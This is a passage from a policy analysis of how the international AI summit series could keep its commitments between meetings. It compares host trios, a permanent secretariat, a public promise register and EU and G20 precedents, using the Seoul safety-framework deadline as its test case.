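Velasco and colleagues make a serious case against their own proposed reforms. They argue that leaders take a closer interest in a summit they can shape, and that the leaders' involvement adds prestige, which helps sherpas win promises from other governments. Rigid rules could weaken that interest and deter some countries from attending. But Velasco and colleagues admit that the early successes might owe more to determined leaders in Britain and France than to the loose arrangements.

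A permanent office is also harder to create because the AI summits began before there was an organisation to run them. Governments normally found an organisation by treaty first, and its staff then run the meetings, as the UN climate secretariat does. For the AI summits, governments would have to give up some control and find some money for a meeting that already takes place without an office. Velasco and colleagues therefore regard lasting political will as a bigger problem than the choice of design.

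The New Delhi summit offers some support for leaving hosts free, since India won more signatures than France had, including the American and British ones. But it won them with a text that committed signatories to very little. Leaving hosts free seems to help with attendance and signatures, but it is much less clear that it helps with keeping promises.

### What governments had adopted by 2026

Under the memo's ambitious timetable, governments were to name the next three hosts and start on a secretariat within six months, then introduce standard handover procedures and joint planning within a year. Eighteen months later, in their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that the series had grown and that its hosts were known through 2028, but thought its informal structures still limited its long-term effect on policy.

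| Recommendation of January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regions take turns, countries bid, a core group chooses two years ahead | Hosts for 2027 and 2028 known since February; no vote |
| A small team that stays for several summits | None; each host appoints its own |
| Separate tracks for advanced AI and wider benefits | Not adopted |
| Three successive hosts plan together | The UAE is a partner for Geneva; no published joint programme |
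| Annual summits with meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva; no regular interim meetings |
| Regular contact with the UN | Geneva summit due to run back to back with the ITU's AI for Good |

The update again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. It argued that a larger public event should not come at the expense of steady work on frontier AI. None of its fourteen signatories was among the five authors from Chinese organisations who had signed the first memo. That may only reflect who was available, but China's agreement would matter a good deal to any lasting secretariat.

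Naming two hosts at once is the closest match to the memo, but governments did not use the memo's method to choose them. Switzerland and the UAE had competed for 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*. An Indian official told the newspaper that the process was informal and favoured whoever moved first. The first country to show interest negotiates with the others in line, and the current host has little part in it. Some of the article's details may be unreliable, since it also named Israel as host for 2028, which President Parmelin's announcement contradicted a day later.

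In the same article, a Swiss official said New Delhi had no co-chair because India's role in Paris had been "a last-minute decision" and the Indians had not raised the idea of repeating it. Governments have thus never made the shared host a rule, and each host decides whether to have a co-chair.

### A public register of promises

Civil society groups have focused more on oversight than on the choice of host. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* argues that the organisation of the summits has lacked coherence and left civil society and academics little influence over agendas and results. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at the online workshop that Swiss officials co-hosted in May 2026 suggested a register as part of the remedy.

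Each promise would have an entry with a named owner and a timeline. Someone would review progress midway between summits, and an independent monitor would check what the owners reported. Participants discussed several models, including the UN's review of each country's human rights record, which supplied the idea of tracking progress with traffic-light colours. They also discussed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, through which governments and companies disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals, and the Global Network Initiative's system for holding its member companies to account. The Global Network Initiative's summary of the discussion may therefore favour its own system.

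The regional groups differed on how much formal structure they wanted. North American participants liked named members and annual reviews, but thought a simple tracker would be more achievable at first. The Asian group proposed that anyone organising a summit session should name an owner and a review process for each promise made there. Latin American participants wanted enforceable language on human rights, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains, which goes far beyond anything governments have signed at a summit. Workshop participants generally thought that none of this needed a new bureaucracy.

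A register works only if the promises in it are specific. The Seoul company commitments would have been easy to enter because they came from sixteen named companies and had a deadline. Most of the New Delhi Declaration would have been harder to enter because governments mainly "noted" voluntary products. If drafters knew that every promise would go on a public list, some might write more precisely, but others might promise less. The companies' experience after Seoul suggests that both are possible.

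Partnership on AI has pledged to track the summits' commitments as an outside organization, which it can do without any host's permission. It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and said it would discuss progress with a wider audience at AI for Good and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But it works closely with AI companies, and its official event in New Delhi included speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, both of which signed the Seoul commitments. Its announcement did not explain how it would decide whether a company had kept a promise.

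Workshop participants also wanted to connect the summit promises to the UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a joint secretariat, which consists of the UN Secretary-General's executive office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to the United Nations (2026). These bodies could keep a register without much extra staff. The obstacle is political, because the United States rejects global governance of AI, and the Swiss, who want to make the summit series more permanent, are anxious not to duplicate the UN's work.

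### What the EU and the G20 can teach

The chair of the EU's Council changes every six months. In 2002, with ten countries about to join, heads of government asked successive chairs to work more closely together, and six of them wrote a joint programme for 2004 to 2006. Vieira and Kajnč Lange recount that cooperation over three years proved difficult, and that in September 2006 governments replaced it with groups of three chairs and eighteen-month programmes. The new rules required each trio to submit a joint draft programme but did not specify how its members should otherwise cooperate.

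Vieira and Kajnč Lange studied how the first trio, Germany, Portugal and Slovenia, handled one subject, the principle that EU policies on matters such as trade and fishing should take account of poorer countries' development. They used official documents and forty anonymous interviews to look for signs that the three governments communicated reliably, consulted each other, avoided contradicting each other, and searched for real agreement instead of hiding their differences.

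They found that the three cooperated in a distinctive way in every part of the chair's job except representing the EU abroad. Joint management of the Council's work contributed most to continuity. This is encouraging for a shared programme and suggests that the value lies more in ordinary tasks, such as scheduling and preparing meetings, than in grand statements of priority.

However, this case is probably a favourable one, because the three governments had chosen the subject as a focus for their cooperation and were the first to try the format. Vieira and Kajnč Lange mention anecdotal accounts that the second trio, France, the Czech Republic and Sweden, was dysfunctional. The rules had hardly changed between the two trios, which suggests that a joint programme works when its members want it to.

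Studies of EU lawmaking are less encouraging. Warntjen (2013), in *The rotating Council presidency hinders legislative continuity in the Council*, argues that frequent changes of chair sometimes disrupt decisions on legislation. According to his longer article, *The Elusive Goal of Continuity?* (2013), new chairs with different priorities can cause major delay. While negotiating the Lisbon Treaty, governments considered lengthening the chair's term to as much as a year, but instead created a full-time president of the European Council with a term of two and a half years. The chair still rotates every six months in the meetings of ministers and working groups, where most legislative work takes place, and Warntjen judges that the compromise does not provide enough continuity.

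The EU still uses trios. *How does the Presidency work in practice?*, from the Dublin think tank IIEA, describes the one formed by Ireland, Lithuania and Greece for July 2026 to December 2027, which has a shared programme alongside each country's own six-month plan. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Eighteen-month programme of the Council* (2026) opens with the motto "three corners, but one compass" and a paragraph about geography and common purpose, which any three governments could agree to. Governments drafting a shared programme for the AI summits would also be tempted to stay general, and broad themes have already been the easiest thing to carry from one summit to the next.

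The biggest difference between the EU and the summits is that EU trios add some continuity to a system that already has a great deal, while AI hosts would rely on trios for nearly all of theirs. The cover note of that draft came from the Council's General Secretariat, a permanent staff that serves whichever country holds the chair. Governments also fixed the order of chairs for 2006 to 2018 in advance, and a proposed law remains before the Council even if a new chair dislikes it.

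The G20 is closer to the AI summits, because it too is informal and has no secretariat of its own. It has lasted a long time, which shows that leaders can keep meeting on that basis. But Velasco and colleagues do not measure how well its troika follows up on old promises, and the G20 also draws on the OECD's staff. G20 members know they will be back the following year, whereas the guest list of each AI summit depends on its host.

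### The Seoul deadline under each option

The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to one case where follow-up between summits failed, the company safety frameworks due by the Paris summit. France never published an assessment of them, and the organisers weakened the sentence about "clear monitoring" in the draft statement. The comparison is partly guesswork, since nobody can know how governments would have behaved under other rules.

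**Joint hosting.** If Britain had co-hosted the Paris summit, its officials would have seen the weaker sentence early enough to object. France would then have had to restore the stronger wording, find a compromise or accept a deadlock. Co-hosting with South Korea would have changed much less, because its president was under suspension and it had never shown much interest in thresholds.

Under a troika, Britain and South Korea would have sat with France as previous hosts, and India would have joined as the next one. Only Britain had a strong reason to press the companies, so a private discussion seems more likely than a public review. A troika would have helped more after the Paris summit, because India would have taken part in that discussion and France would have stayed on to advise in New Delhi. This assumes that India had been chosen in time, but Modi offered to host on the last day of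 the Paris summit, so two years' notice matters as much as the troika itself.

Britain, South Korea and France could have agreed on a shared programme up to the Paris summit, since all three were known as hosts from November 2023. They would have had to add the company deadline halfway through, because it dates from May 2024, but the timing was good because the French working groups started that summer. The programme would at least have put on record a French promise to hold a review session. But it would have ended in Paris, leaving no one responsible for the six companies that had published nothing acceptable or nothing at all.

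France had a steering committee of about forty members, and the follow-up still disappeared. The smaller committee that Velasco and colleagues proposed might have done better if it had scheduled a review in autumn 2024. But by late January 2025 it would have included a new US administration that disliked anything resembling supervision of American companies. The leading AI companies would also have had seats, possibly as observers, on a committee deciding whether to examine them.

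**A small permanent team** would have needed the least enthusiasm from France. Staff could have written to the companies in the autumn, collected what they published and issued a list on the opening day. METR produced much the same list from public documents, so this is not a large job. Judging the contents would have been harder, because staff who answer to governments might hesitate to say that a company from a powerful member state had set no thresholds. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is a useful guide, because it published on time for Paris but could not get its work mentioned in the governments' statement.

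The Paris summit came close to testing the proposal for a register with reviews. The conference that the British institute and GovAI held in November 2024, where companies gave updates on their frameworks, amounted to a mid-cycle review. The ITU reported that a civil society tracker graded all sixteen companies after the deadline. But hardly any company published a first framework after that.

The unofficial tracker had no deadline and no host willing to present its results. An official register could have given companies without a framework until the New Delhi summit and presented their names to the leaders there. It would also have listed Mistral, the French developer that the Paris organisers were promoting, among them. A register gets results through this kind of embarrassment, which also gives a host a good reason to keep one out of its own summit.
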